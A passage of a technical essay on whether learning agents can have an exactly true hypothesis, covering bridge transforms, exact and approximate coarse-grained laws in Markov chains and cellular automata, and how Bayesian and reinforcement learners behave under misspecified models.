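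For this to work, a hypothesis has to cover both physics and mathematics, as a joint belief about the state of the universe and the outputs of programs, including programs the agent has not run. The two parts have to be connected. For example, if a computer is about to display the result of a calculation, an agent that does not know the result is uncertain about both the result and what the screen will show, but it knows that they will agree.

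The bridge transform is a mathematical operation that uses these connections to determine which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if changing the program's output would change how the universe looks. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is the only thing that might depend on it. If the lamp is just as likely to be on when the output is 0 as when it is 1, nothing in the world shows that the program has run. If the lamp is on exactly when the output is 1, the program has certainly run. If the lamp is on 90% of the time when the output is 1 and 30% of the time when it is 0, the two distributions overlap by 40%, and the program runs with a probability of at least 60%.

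The agent applies this test to itself. Its program takes a history of observations as input and outputs an action. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent supposes first that it would raise its left hand on seeing one, and then that it would raise its right. If the universe would look different in the two cases, the agent's program is running somewhere in that universe with a red room as its input, so the agent exists there and sees a red room.

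This removes the bits that a bridge rule would take, because the agent's knowledge of its own program does the same job. It also deals with the towel, since a law that changed when one camera went dark would again need a long description of the camera. It makes no difference whether a universe runs the agent's program once or 80 times with a given input. Kosoy considers this an advantage, because there is no clear way to count copies. For example, a computer that performs each step twice to catch errors could count as one copy or two.

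The theory puts a strange restriction on what agents can want. The bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but it can never rule this out, because a more detailed look at the world might always reveal the program. Kosoy and Appel show that an agent's preferences must therefore never count the running of additional programs as a loss. An agent that cares only about its own experiences must treat death as the worst possible outcome. They admit that people do not seem to have such preferences. When they published the theory, they had not yet proved any regret bounds for it, so the claim that physicalist agents learn faster was still a conjecture.

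### What an address leaves to compute

None of these methods reduces the work of predicting what is at the agent's location. The bridge transform may add to it, because the agent has to compare how the universe would turn out if its program gave different outputs. Kosoy told Filan that the computation an infra-Bayesian agent needs depends on its prior, and that a bounded version of the Solomonoff prior makes the agent computable but "still very, very expensive", as it does for an ordinary Bayesian agent.

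An address does not lower Lloyd's estimate of 10^120 operations. It lets the agent ignore everything too far away to affect it, but the estimate already covers only the matter close enough for its light to have reached us. Starting from the present instead of the Big Bang would save time, but the agent would need to know the present state over a huge region, and the laws and the address do not contain that information. Light travels 300,000 kilometres in a second, so the contents of one litre a second from now can depend on anything in a surrounding sphere of about 10^29 litres.

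In the earlier toy world, the law scrambles a string 2^80 times between observations, and the bridge rule is simply that the agent sees the string's first bit. This rule completes the agent's description of its world, but the next bit still takes just as long to compute.

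## Whether coarse-grained models can be exactly true

The computational demands described so far come from following the physics in full detail, which an agent may not need to do. A weather forecaster tracks pressure and temperature, and a bank tracks account balances, without computing anything about individual atoms. A coarse-grained model tracks groups of physical states, such as all the states of a room at a given temperature, instead of individual states. If the groups obeyed exact laws of their own and those laws took little computation to run, an agent could have a usable hypothesis that was exactly true at that level without simulating the underlying physics.

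### When a group of states has its own law

Suppose a system moves at random between three states, a, b and c, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state. Such a system is a Markov chain. The agent's coarse model treats b and c as a single state, B, so it needs a probability for the move from B to a.

Suppose a coarse model treats states b and c as a single state. If b and c both move to a with probability 0.2, the coarse model is exact, because the forecast is 0.2 whichever of the two states the system is in. If b moves to a with probability 0.2 and c with probability 0.5, the right forecast lies between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on how likely the system is to be in c.

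The general condition, called lumpability, is that any two fine states in the same group must have the same probability of moving into each group at the next step. If the agent can act on the system, this must hold for every available action.

When the condition fails, the history of the coarse states can contain information about the hidden detail. Suppose that from either a or b, the system moves to a with probability 0.2, to b with probability 0.4 and to c with probability 0.4, while from c it moves to a half the time and otherwise stays in c. Just after the system enters B, it is equally likely to be in b or c, so the probability that it returns to a on the next step is 35%. If it is still in B a step later, it is more likely to be in c, and the probability of a return rises to 41%, then 44%, then 46% with each further step in B, approaching 50%. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas,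 Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses a chain of this kind to show that an exact model of the coarse states may need infinitely many states, one for each length of stay in B, even though the fine model needs only three.

Rosas and colleagues call a coarse level informationally closed if knowing the fine states would not improve forecasts of the coarse ones. They prove that such a level is also computationally closed, meaning that one can get the simplest complete model of the coarse process by merging states in the simplest complete model of the fine process. A level can be computationally closed without being informationally closed.

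In their example, a chain has four states. From state 1 or 3 it moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from state 2 or 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. States 1 and 2 form one group, and states 3 and 4 form the other. If the chain starts in a random state, the sequence of groups is exactly like a series of fair coin flips, but the current state determines the next group. The coin-flip model is therefore exactly true for an agent that only ever sees the groups, but it gives a wrong forecast as soon as the agent sees a state.

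### Models with exact large-scale laws

Rosas and colleagues describe the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers as a closed system. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule out of n moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the left chamber, their number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. Both probabilities depend only on z. For 40 molecules, a model of the count has 41 states, compared with about a trillion arrangements of individual molecules.

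Under certain conditions, a simulation of refugees moving between camps can also track only the number of people in each place, without following individuals, and still give exactly the right probabilities. The amount of computation then depends mainly on the number of places.

These models close because their parts are interchangeable. In the Ehrenfest model, every molecule is equally likely to move. In a real gas, molecules near the opening are more likely to cross, so the count alone does not determine the probability of the next crossing.

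Without a special reason of this kind, exact closure is very unlikely. The three-state chain has six free probabilities, and lumpability requires two of the chances of moving to state a to be exactly equal. If the probabilities were picked at random, this would happen with probability zero. A conservation law is another special reason. A quantity that never changes is always closed, since its present value determines its future value, but a forecast that the total energy of a sealed system will stay the same is of limited use for planning.

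### Cellular automata

Exact coarse-grained laws are common among elementary cellular automata, a family of simple deterministic worlds. Each automaton is a row of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules.

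Some of these rules appear to be computationally irreducible. No algorithm can find the state of such a system after a million steps faster than by working through every step, as Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that such systems are why complex natural phenomena are so hard to model.

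Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with one coarse cell. They looked for a rule under which one step of the coarse row would match N steps of the original from every possible starting pattern. They accepted only exact matches, and found them for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or black and white exchanged. They suspect that more computing power would have found matches for these too.

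Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Suppose we group its cells into blocks of three and count a block as black only if all three cells are black. The coarse row then follows rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black a step earlier. Black stretches shrink steadily from both ends, so they are easy to predict. The coarse model omits all patterns narrower than a block. Replacing a block that is not all black with another that is also not all black can change the original pattern over an ever wider area, but the coarse pattern stays the same.

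The result for rule 110 is less useful. This rule is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation, and it is the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be provably irreducible. The five-cell pattern white, black, white, black, white can appear only in its starting row. If we count blocks with this pattern as black and all others as white, the coarse row is entirely white after one step and stays that way. This law is exact, but it predicts only that one pattern will not reappear.

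Israeli and Goldenfeld also coarse-grained rule 110 by merging only blocks whose differences have no lasting effect. With blocks of 12 cells, this removed 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks, or 28%. The resulting coarse law keeps the interesting behaviour but remains irreducible and as hard to predict as the original. They found another coarse law for rule 110 that is easy to run but provides almost no information.

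They also argue, mainly from numerical experiments, that almost every cellular automaton can be coarse-grained if the blocks are large enough. But the proposed general result again relies on patterns that never recur, so it does not guarantee a law about anything an agent wants to know.

Whether an exact coarse law helps an agent depends on what the agent needs to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe a world in which each cell contains a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. An agent that sees and cares about only the digits has an exact law that is easy to run, but an agent whose rewards depend on the letters does not.

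### Natural latents

Closure concerns how a system changes over time. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask a related question, which is when different agents can be sure of having the same coarse variables. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. It is natural over two parts of the world if it meets two conditions:

- Once one knows the latent, neither part gives any further information about the other.
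- One can work out the latent from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated portions of the gas. Measuring either portion gives nearly the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one portion gives almost no further information about the motion in the other.

Suppose two agents make the same predictions about the two parts, and each has a latent that accounts for all the dependence between the parts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the first agent's latent is natural, the second agent's latent determines it. So an agent that explained the gas with quite different concepts would still have the information needed to work out the temperature.

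The theorem allows for errors, measured in bits. If the parts have ε₁ bits of dependence given the second agent's latent, and either part alone leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the first agent's latent, then the second latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the first. For example, suppose the parts are two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. The first agent's latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch, and the second agent's latent is the bias. The first batch determines the first latent exactly. If all biases were equally likely at the start, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, so ε₂ is 0.058. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε₁ is zero, and the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch.

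Wentworth and Lorell expect the same idea to apply across time. If one feature of a system almost certainly survives for a long period while everything else gets thoroughly mixed, that feature should be an approximate natural latent between the beginning and end of the period. This describes well what makes a coarse variable worth tracking.

The theorem about natural latents does not make the world realizable. An exact natural latent exists only if two parts of a system share some feature with certainty and are otherwise independent. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents do not always exist and that the interesting ones are usually approximate. The theorem also assumes that the agents already agree in their predictions, and two agents can agree and both be slightly wrong.

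### Why a short law leaves room for higher levels

A reasoner with unlimited computing power and a preference for short programs would seem to have no use for coarse-grained models. In a 2025 online discussion of world-models, a commenter pointed out that if the lowest-level laws are very short, those laws and the initial conditions already generate all of history. Adding descriptions of temperature, cells or governments would not make the program any shorter.

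One possible answer is that unknown details of the initial state act as noise. If that state consists of numbers with endless digits, later and later digits come to matter as time passes, so simulating a longer history takes a longer description of the start. To anyone who knows only the early digits, the later ones act like random disturbances. Large-scale structures might then be a compact way to convey some of those digits. This is speculative, and it fails if the digits follow a simple rule, as they would if the universe had the kind of simple initial state that Tegmark assumes.

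The puzzle also assumes that the reasoner wants to describe everything. An agent that only reads a thermometer could describe the readings in fewer bits with a coarse law, because it would not need the long decoder that extracts them from quantum fields. This advantage shrinks as the agent observes more kinds of things, since one physics program can be used to describe them all.

Limited computation gives a stronger reason for higher levels. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure how much structure an observer can find in data with a fixed amount of computing time. Among all programs that run within the limit, one chooses the program with the smallest total:

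length of the program + its expected log loss on the data.

The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, and the remaining loss is the data's time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this observer. Both can change with the time limit. For an efficient observer without the seed, pseudorandom bits have almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy.

Finzi and colleagues tested this on cellular automata by training neural networks to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. The networks soon learned all they could from rule 15, which produces regular patterns. They made no progress on rule 30, one of the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain. They kept improving on rule 54, and its data had high epiplexity.

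Rule 54 produces small patterns called gliders, which travel along the row and collide in regular ways. In a further experiment, one type of network predicted the final row directly, while another could compute the steps in between. With little computing power, the direct network did better. As computing power increased, its estimated description length at first rose, which Finzi and colleagues attribute to its recognising more kinds of glider and collision. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step network did better and the description length dropped sharply, probably because this network had learned the short rule itself.

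Describing gliders was therefore worthwhile only when running the rule took too much computation. This resolves the puzzle, but it creates a difficulty for the attempt to rescue realizability. The observer with less computing power needed a longer hypothesis than the true law, and its knowledge of gliders only approximated what the law would do. The best program within a time limit is the one with the smallest total, and that program need not be exactly true.

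### Computers, codes and other agents

Closure fails when something turns small differences into large ones, and people build many machines that do this. Two computers may have the same appearance, weight and temperature but differ in one stored bit that decides whether a dam's gates open at noon. A model that tracks only these three properties puts both computers in the same group, although they lead to very different futures.

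Rosas and colleagues use computers as their main illustration of closure. When a program sets c equal to a + b, the result depends on the values of a and b, and the spins of the electrons in the transistors make no difference. A model that tracked every bit could be exact as long as the hardware never failed. But eight gigabytes of memory hold 64 billion bits, and if there is no shortcut for predicting the program's output, predicting it takes about as much computation as running the program. So there may be a closed level that the agent lacks the memory or computing power to use.

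An agent may be unable to use a model even if the model takes little computation to run. Suppose a general is about to receive an encrypted order either to attack or to retreat. A model that records only the length of the message groups both orders together, even though the general's army will do something different in each case. Tracking every character and the general's key would restore closure, and decrypting the message would take a fraction of a second, but an agent without the key can't do this.

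Other agents can also make closure fail, because they can base a decision on anything they notice, such as the last digit on a receipt. An opponent may even choose a detail because the agent's model leaves it out. Much of what an agent plans for involves people, machines and messages, so closure tends to fail where the agent most needs good forecasts.

An agent could switch to a finer model in such cases, but it would have to know when. MIRI points out that models at different levels do not match exactly and may contradict each other. A contradiction may be harmless, since the coarser model was only an approximation, or it may mean one of the models is seriously wrong.

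### Exact and approximate closure

An exactly closed level can restore realizability for an agent whose observations depend only on that level. Suppose an agent sees how many molecules are in the left chamber of the Ehrenfest model and has 99 hypotheses about q, from 1% to 99%. If the true q is 37%, one hypothesis is exactly right, so the merging theorem and the loss bound both apply. The agent can ignore the individual molecules. The objection about computing requirements doesn't apply either, because each forecast takes only a few arithmetic operations.

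The exact laws found by Rosas and colleagues and by Israeli and Goldenfeld all belong to idealised models. In a real gas, the temperature of a small region fluctuates as molecules move in and out, and the usual equation for heat flow omits these fluctuations. Adding random noise to the equation could make it exactly true only if the noise had exactly the right probabilities given everything the agent had seen so far.

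Approximate closure does not restore realizability, however good the approximation. In the three-state chain, suppose b moves to a with probability 0.2 and c moves to a with probability 0.21. An agent that uses 0.205 for the whole group B is never wrong by more than half a percentage point. But if all its hypotheses give B a fixed probability of moving to a, none of them is exactly true, and its total loss compared with the truth can grow without limit, even if slowly. The agent could add a hypothesis in which the probability depends on how long the system has been in B. That works for three states, but in a real gas the corresponding hypothesis might have to include the molecules.

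## Whether an approximately correct model is good enough

A defender of realizability could ask only for an approximately true model. The agent that used 0.205 for all of group B was never wrong by more than half a percentage point, and few decisions depend on an error that small. Statisticians routinely work with false models. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, starts from the premise that the assumed model "almost never exactly represents how the data were generated".

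### Predicting as well as the best available model

The best argument for approximate models is that the loss bound holds for false hypotheses too. If the class contains a model that forecasts the weather well with little compute, the agent will soon forecast about as well as that model. In MIRI's essay, Demski and Garrabrant compare the hypotheses to experts and their weights to the agent's trust in them. Even if every expert is wrong about the world, one who keeps forecasting better than the agent gains trust until the agent copies that expert.

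Jewson describes another justification of Bayes' rule that does not require a true hypothesis. Among all the ways to distribute weight over the hypotheses, the posterior (the weights after updating) has the smallest total:

average log loss of the hypotheses on the data + divergence of the weights from the prior.

For an agent that wants to keep its log loss low, Bayes' rule is a compromise between fitting the data and keeping its prior beliefs, and it makes sense even if every hypothesis is false.

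### Simple agents in complex worlds

Some results cover decisions as well as forecasts. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) designed an agent that can operate in a world of any complexity. It keeps only a short summary of its history and a table that estimates how much reward will follow each action in each summarized situation, and it has no hypotheses about how the world works. The estimates start high, so the agent tries each action until experience lowers that action's estimate.

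In their example, the agent runs a service station and sees only whether a customer is present. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs $0.50 per time step, while slow service is free but often takes longer. The agent isn't told that the arrival rate depends on the longest of the last dozen service times. Two agents of a more conventional design stayed with slow service, even though one of them tried a little fast service to see whether it helped. The agent with the table eventually found that its choices affected how many customers came, and it earned more.

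The guarantee depends on distortion, which measures how much the agent's summaries hide about future reward. Two histories with the same summary can differ in the total future reward that the best policy could collect after a given action, and the distortion is the largest such difference. In the long run, the agent's average reward per step falls short of the best possible by at most four times the distortion. The time the agent needs to reach this level depends on the number of summaries and actions and on how long the best summary-based policy takes to reach its long-run average reward, but not on the complexity of the world.

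This is close to what a defender of approximate models needs, but the assumptions are strong. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the average shortfall cannot exceed 1, and the bound is informative only if the distortion is below 1/4. Distortion compares rewards over a long future, so two situations that look alike to the agent must differ over that whole future by less than a quarter of the maximum reward for a single step. The two computers that differ in one bit controlling a dam would break this condition. The best summary-based policy must also reach its usual average reward from every possible history, losing no more than a fixed amount of reward, which rules out worlds where a mistake can do permanent damage.

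A model can also be inaccurate in ways that make no difference to planning. A planner uses a model to calculate the reward for an action plus the expected value of the state it leads to. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent if this calculation gives the same results with either model, for chosen sets of policies and ways of valuing states. If the sets include every policy and every way of valuing states, only the true model is value equivalent to the environment. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence underlies the success of systems such as MuZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level.

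However, a learner that judges models by log loss may pass over a value-equivalent one. Grimm and colleagues prove this for maximum likelihood, which picks the model with the lowest average log loss, and expect the same of Bayesian inference. Suppose a robot has room to model either a flickering screen or a door, but not both. The screen shows a complicated but predictable pattern, so modelling it reduces log loss by many bits per second, while modelling the door barely reduces it. A robot that minimises log loss would therefore model the screen, even if its reward depends only on getting through the door.

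Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, let the agent choose what to leave out. They imagine a world made of many smaller worlds, in which the first gives a reward of up to 1 per step, the second up to 1/2, the third up to 1/3 and so on. An agent that tries to learn all of them wastes time on details that add almost no reward. Their algorithm instead targets the simplest model that keeps the loss acceptable, or the best model that fits the agent's capacity, and they prove a bound on its regret. But the bound is on regret averaged over the agent's prior, and it assumes that the true world was drawn from that prior. The agent can plan with a simplified model only because its prior already covers the true one.

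### Laplace's rule in two worlds

Whether a false model does any harm depends on how the world differs from it. Suppose an agent believes that a coin has some fixed bias and considers all biases equally likely at first. After h heads in n flips, its probability for heads on the next flip is

(h + 1)/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. For the alternating coin, the forecast settles at 50%, as it did with the 99 hypotheses. This error does little harm, because the long-run frequency is right and an agent would see no reason to take bets at even odds.

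*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* contrasts this with a coin that lands in alternating runs of heads and tails, starting with a single head, with each run twice as long as the one before. After 1,023 flips, a run of 512 tails has just ended and the agent has seen 682 tails in total, so it gives tails a probability of 683/1,025, or about two thirds. The next 1,024 flips are all heads, which raises the agent's probability of heads to about two thirds just before 2,048 tails in a row. The forecast swings between one third and two thirds for ever, and at the end of every run it favours the outcome that won't occur in the next run.

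The loss bound holds throughout. After 2,047 flips, the agent has lost about 1,885 bits, fewer than if it had forecast 50% every time. But someone who gave a 99% chance to a repeat of the previous flip would have lost only about 97 bits. The outcome the agent considers more likely occurs on about two thirds of flips, so its forecasts are still of some use. But an agent that bet only at the start of each run would lose every bet.

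The agent's confidence in its hypotheses can behave even worse than its forecasts. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is one third and that it is two thirds. Each head doubles the weight of the second relative to the first, and each tail halves it. If the agent starts with equal weights, then after 1,023 flips it considers the first 2^341 times as likely as the second. After 2,047 flips, it considers the second 2^683 times as likely as the first. It will keep swinging from near certainty in one false hypothesis to near certainty in the other, however much data it sees.

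### What can go wrong while predictions stay good

Perpetual swings of this kind are one of five problems that Demski and Garrabrant list for agents without a true hypothesis. The others are:

- The agent's probabilities may not match how often things happen.
- Its estimates of statistics such as averages may be arbitrarily bad.
- Its estimates of hidden variables may be bad.
- It may misidentify what causes what.

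An agent whose hypotheses leave out the weather might conclude, for example, that umbrellas make streets wet.

A simple modelling mistake can make an agent overconfident. Suppose someone flips a fair coin 100 times, and a screen shows each result 100 times in a row. An agent that treats the 10,000 readings as separate flips will estimate the bias with a standard error of half a percentage point, but its actual error will typically be around five points. If the experiment continues, both numbers shrink at the same rate, so the typical error remains ten times the standard error. Jewson reviews the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior still centres on the closest-fitting hypothesis, but its spread no longer matches the real error. More data generally does not fix a bad set of hypotheses, although it gradually removes the influence of a bad prior over them.

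The hypothesis that fits best can still be a poor guide. Log loss grows without limit as the probability a hypothesis gives an observation approaches zero, so a few extreme observations can determine which hypothesis fits best. Removing one of them, or slightly changing how a model treats rare events, can lead to very different conclusions.

### Points that are too easy

An agent can fail to find the best hypothesis in its class even when one is clearly best. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) showed this by experiment on a simple curve-fitting problem.

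In the experiment, a fair coin toss determined how each data point was generated. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was random noise around zero. On tails, the point was exactly (0, 0). The best curve was therefore the flat line y = 0. In one version, the learner considered polynomials of degree 0 to 50 and assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere. That assumption was false, because about half of the points had no noise. But the flat line was among the hypotheses, had substantial prior weight, and was the best of them by both log loss and squared error.

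With 100 points, the Bayesian average was a wiggly curve that predicted badly. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to more and more complex curves. The points at (0, 0) caused this, even though they lie exactly on the right line. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed them, ordinary Bayesian learning worked very well.

The learner's log loss was excellent throughout, and better than the flat line's. A mixture of many wiggly curves that all pass near (0, 0) gives precise forecasts there and vague ones elsewhere. These forecasts match the uneven noise better than any single curve in the class can. The loss bound therefore held easily while the estimate of the curve got worse. Grünwald and van Ommen attribute the bad estimate to the same mixing that made the log loss so good.

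Their repair is to learn more slowly. Before updating, the learner takes the probability that each hypothesis gave the data and raises it to a power below 1, about 0.4 in this case. Their SafeBayes method sets the power using the data. In their experiments, it did much better than ordinary Bayes when the assumptions were false and hardly worse when they were true. However, Jewson notes that a single power cannot in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once.

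Grünwald and van Ommen used artificial data and left open how often real data cause the same failure. In another version, with a single large model instead of many, ordinary Bayesian learning eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than a correct model would. Some theorems also guarantee convergence to the best false hypothesis. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) gives sufficient conditions that cover dependent observations. But Bruinsma, Foong and Turner, in *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?*, point out that such theorems need much stronger conditions than those for correct models, and they conclude that people who use false models cannot yet take reassurance from theory.

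### How small errors become large losses

For an agent that plans ahead, errors can build up from step to step. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, so a reward t steps away counts for 0.99^t of its size. A reward of 1 at every step is then worth 100 in total. Suppose also that the agent's model is 99% accurate, meaning that it never misplaces more than 1% of the probability for the next state.

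Now follow one policy in the world and in the model, from the same starting state. After one step, the two probability distributions over states have at least 99% in common. Each further step preserves at least 99% of what they still have in common, so after t steps they share at least 0.99^t. The shared part earns the same reward in both. The rest can differ by at most 1 per step. The error in the policy's estimated value is therefore at most

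sum over t of 0.99^t × (1 − 0.99^t) = 100 − 50.25 = 49.75,

where the first factor is the discount and the second comes from the model's errors.

Lobel and Parr (2024) derived this bound in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* and proved that it is the tightest possible. The older result they improved adds another 1% of error at every step and allows an error of 99 out of 100.

An agent that chooses between policies can undervalue the best one and overvalue a bad one, so it can lose up to twice the error, or 99.5 out of 100. Suppose an agent must choose one of two rooms and stay there. Room A gives a reward of 1 at every step. Room B gives 0.6 once and then nothing. The agent's model is correct except that it adds, at each step, a 1% chance that room A will permanently stop giving rewards and a 1% chance that room B will permanently start giving 1 per step. Under this model,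 room A is worth 50.25 and room B is worth 50.35, so the agent chooses room B and gets 0.6 instead of 100.

This is a worst case. Errors about things that don't affect the reward do no harm, and errors in opposite directions may cancel out. The possible loss also shrinks quickly as the model improves. With an error of 0.01% per step, the agent could lose at most about 2 out of 100. But the accuracy the agent needs depends on how far ahead it plans, so a model that is good enough for the next ten steps may be too inaccurate to use for the next thousand.

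The agent may also never see the evidence that would correct its model. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) considers a retailer who uses a simulator, fitted to past sales, to decide how much stock each shop should order. If a shop sells its whole order, the retailer learns that it could sell that much, but not whether it could have sold more. When demand drifts upwards, the simulator can stay accurate about the orders that the retailer places while getting worse about larger ones. Refitting it to new sales does not help, because those sales contain no information about the larger orders.

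In their analysis, the loss from such a hidden drift grows with the square of time. If the retailer's missed profit rises by $1 each week, for example, the total is $1,378 after one year and $5,460 after two. The retailer can detect the drift only by trying different orders, which costs money if nothing has changed. In a simulation of vending machines, however, no other strategy beat using the original simulator by more than a few percent whenever stocking mistakes were cheap.

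### Low regret in the class and failure outside it

An agent that does well in every world in a broad class may not do reasonably well in worlds outside it. Matolcsi gives examples of this in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*.

Suppose an agent has a good action and a bad action, and the bad one always incurs one more unit of loss. All the agent's hypotheses are bandits, worlds in which each observation depends only on the latest action and chance. The agent's policy is to take the bad action as long as the observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, and to take the good action forever after the first break. In any bandit where the pattern can break, it soon does, so the agent's regret is tiny. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, for instance, the agent takes the bad action only twice on average. But if the world follows the pattern without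 end, the agent takes the bad action forever.

A little noise in the world would not prevent this failure, because a policy can tolerate occasional breaks in the pattern and still have low regret on every bandit. A broader class does not remove the problem either. A class that includes all worlds with finitely many hidden states covers the alternating sequence, but not a sequence with a 1 at every position whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1). The policy could fail on that sequence instead. Such a sequence may be simple and natural in the real world even though every hypothesis in the class makes it extremely unlikely.

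Matolcsi suspects that the alternating example is "contrived", since it is hard to see why anyone would end up with an agent with this flaw. This seems right, because the example proves that low regret within a class does not guarantee sensible behaviour outside it, but doesn't show that real learning algorithms behave this way. Matolcsi also gives a condition that excludes the flaw. If the agent is certain that its actions don't affect its observations, gives every finite sequence of observations some probability, and follows the best policy for its prior, then it never takes an action that is worse in every case.

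Matolcsi's next example removes that certainty. The agent still has a bad action that always adds to its loss, but it also dislikes one of the two observations and thinks its actions might influence which one it sees, though they don't. After a while, the agent notices that the observations spell out a message in Morse code, which says that its actions have not mattered so far, but that it will get a long run of good observations if it keeps taking the bad action until a certain time. The agent complies, but the promised observations don't come. The observations then spell out an apology for the lie and another promise with a later date.

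A Bayesian agent that plans perfectly can be fooled this way repeatedly. Its prior might contain one hypothesis for each date, under which the messages appear until that date and the promise made for it is kept. Each broken promise refutes one of these hypotheses but leaves those with later dates. Hypotheses without messages get almost no posterior probability, because a long text in Morse code is extremely improbable under them. With a suitable prior, the agent keeps taking the bad action for a substantial part of its life. No hypothesis in its class involves permanent harm, and the agent would learn to act well in any world that the class contains, but the class does not contain the world in which the promises continue forever and are always broken.

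This prior is contrived too. Under the Solomonoff prior, a hypothesis that rewards the agent for doing the opposite of what the message asks should have about as much weight as one that rewards obedience. Matolcsi cites a related 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. If every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 1 and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary, perhaps even uncomputable, a rescaled version of Solomonoff's method still learns to predict the even-numbered bits, even though the whole sequence can be outside the hypothesis class. Matolcsi did not know whether this still holds if the even-numbered bits are random with a fixed bias, or whether an agent that acts on such forecasts would resist the false promises.

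### Adding hypotheses along the way

When none of their theories fits, people usually look for a new one, but a standard Bayesian agent can use only the hypotheses in its prior. The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed an "open-minded" Bayesianism in which the agent adds hypotheses as someone thinks of them. In one version, the agent reserves some prior probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "something I have not thought of yet", and gives each new hypothesis a share of that probability.

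de Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, examines whether such an agent still converges to the truth once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis. It does if the number of later additions is finite, because after the last one it is an ordinary Bayesian agent with a grain of truth. If new hypotheses keep arriving, it can fail. Suppose a coin is fair and the agent already has the hypothesis that it is fair. Again and again, someone proposes a new theory that predicts heads on the next flip with certainty, and the agent gives it a probability of 60%. Each time, the agent's forecast for heads is at least 60%, so it never settles at 50%.

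Limiting the prior probability of new hypotheses does not solve this, because their inventors have already seen the data. After 100 fair flips, anyone can propose a theory that lists the exact results so far and then predicts heads. This theory assigns those results a probability of 1, while the fair-coin hypothesis assigns them 2^−100. So a prior of about 2^−100 is enough to make the new theory about as probable as the true one.

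de Heide's solution is to give newcomers no credit for the past. The agent treats each new hypothesis as if it had forecast the old data exactly as well as the agent itself did, and the catch-all limits the total prior probability available. With both rules in place, the agent's forecasts of the next observation do converge after someone has proposed the truth. The price is that a new theory gets no support from old evidence, so general relativity would have gained nothing by explaining the orbit of Mercury.

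This repair has a more basic limitation for an embedded agent, because the theorem applies only once the true hypothesis is in the class, and the agent may be unable to run that hypothesis. Adding hypotheses can still provide better approximations. Bruinsma and colleagues recommend a less formal version of the same practice, in which people use Bayes' rule to work out what follows from a set of assumptions, compare the results with the data, and revise the assumptions if the fit is poor. They warn that this can mean using the same data both to invent a model and to test it.

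### What a probability means if every hypothesis is false

The probability of a hypothesis is normally the probability that it is true, so an agent that knows all its hypotheses are approximations should apparently give each of them a probability of zero. The philosopher Olav Vassend has raised this problem, noting that scientists often assign probabilities to hypotheses they know to be false.

One answer is that the probabilities are conditional, so a hypothesis with a probability of 70% has that probability on the assumption that some hypothesis in the class is true. De Heide notes that this fits how statisticians work, since they adopt a model without committing to its truth. But the agent has to act in the actual world, where it knows the assumption is false, and it is unclear why it should then rely on these probabilities.

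The 70% also can't be safely read as the probability that this hypothesis is the closest to the truth, because Bayes' rule does not reliably produce such probabilities. For the agent with 99 hypotheses and a coin whose true bias is 64.5%, the two nearest hypotheses, 64% and 65%, are almost exactly equally good. But small chance differences in the number of heads add up, and after a million flips there is about a 50% chance that the agent considers one of the two over a million times as likely as the other. Which one it prefers is mostly luck. Its forecasts are excellent, but its near certainty does not reflect any real difference between the hypotheses. In the world of doubling runs, no fixed bias remains the closest. Which hypothesis is closest also depends on the measure of error, and Grünwald and van Ommen's learner shows that good log loss can accompany a very bad estimate of the curve.

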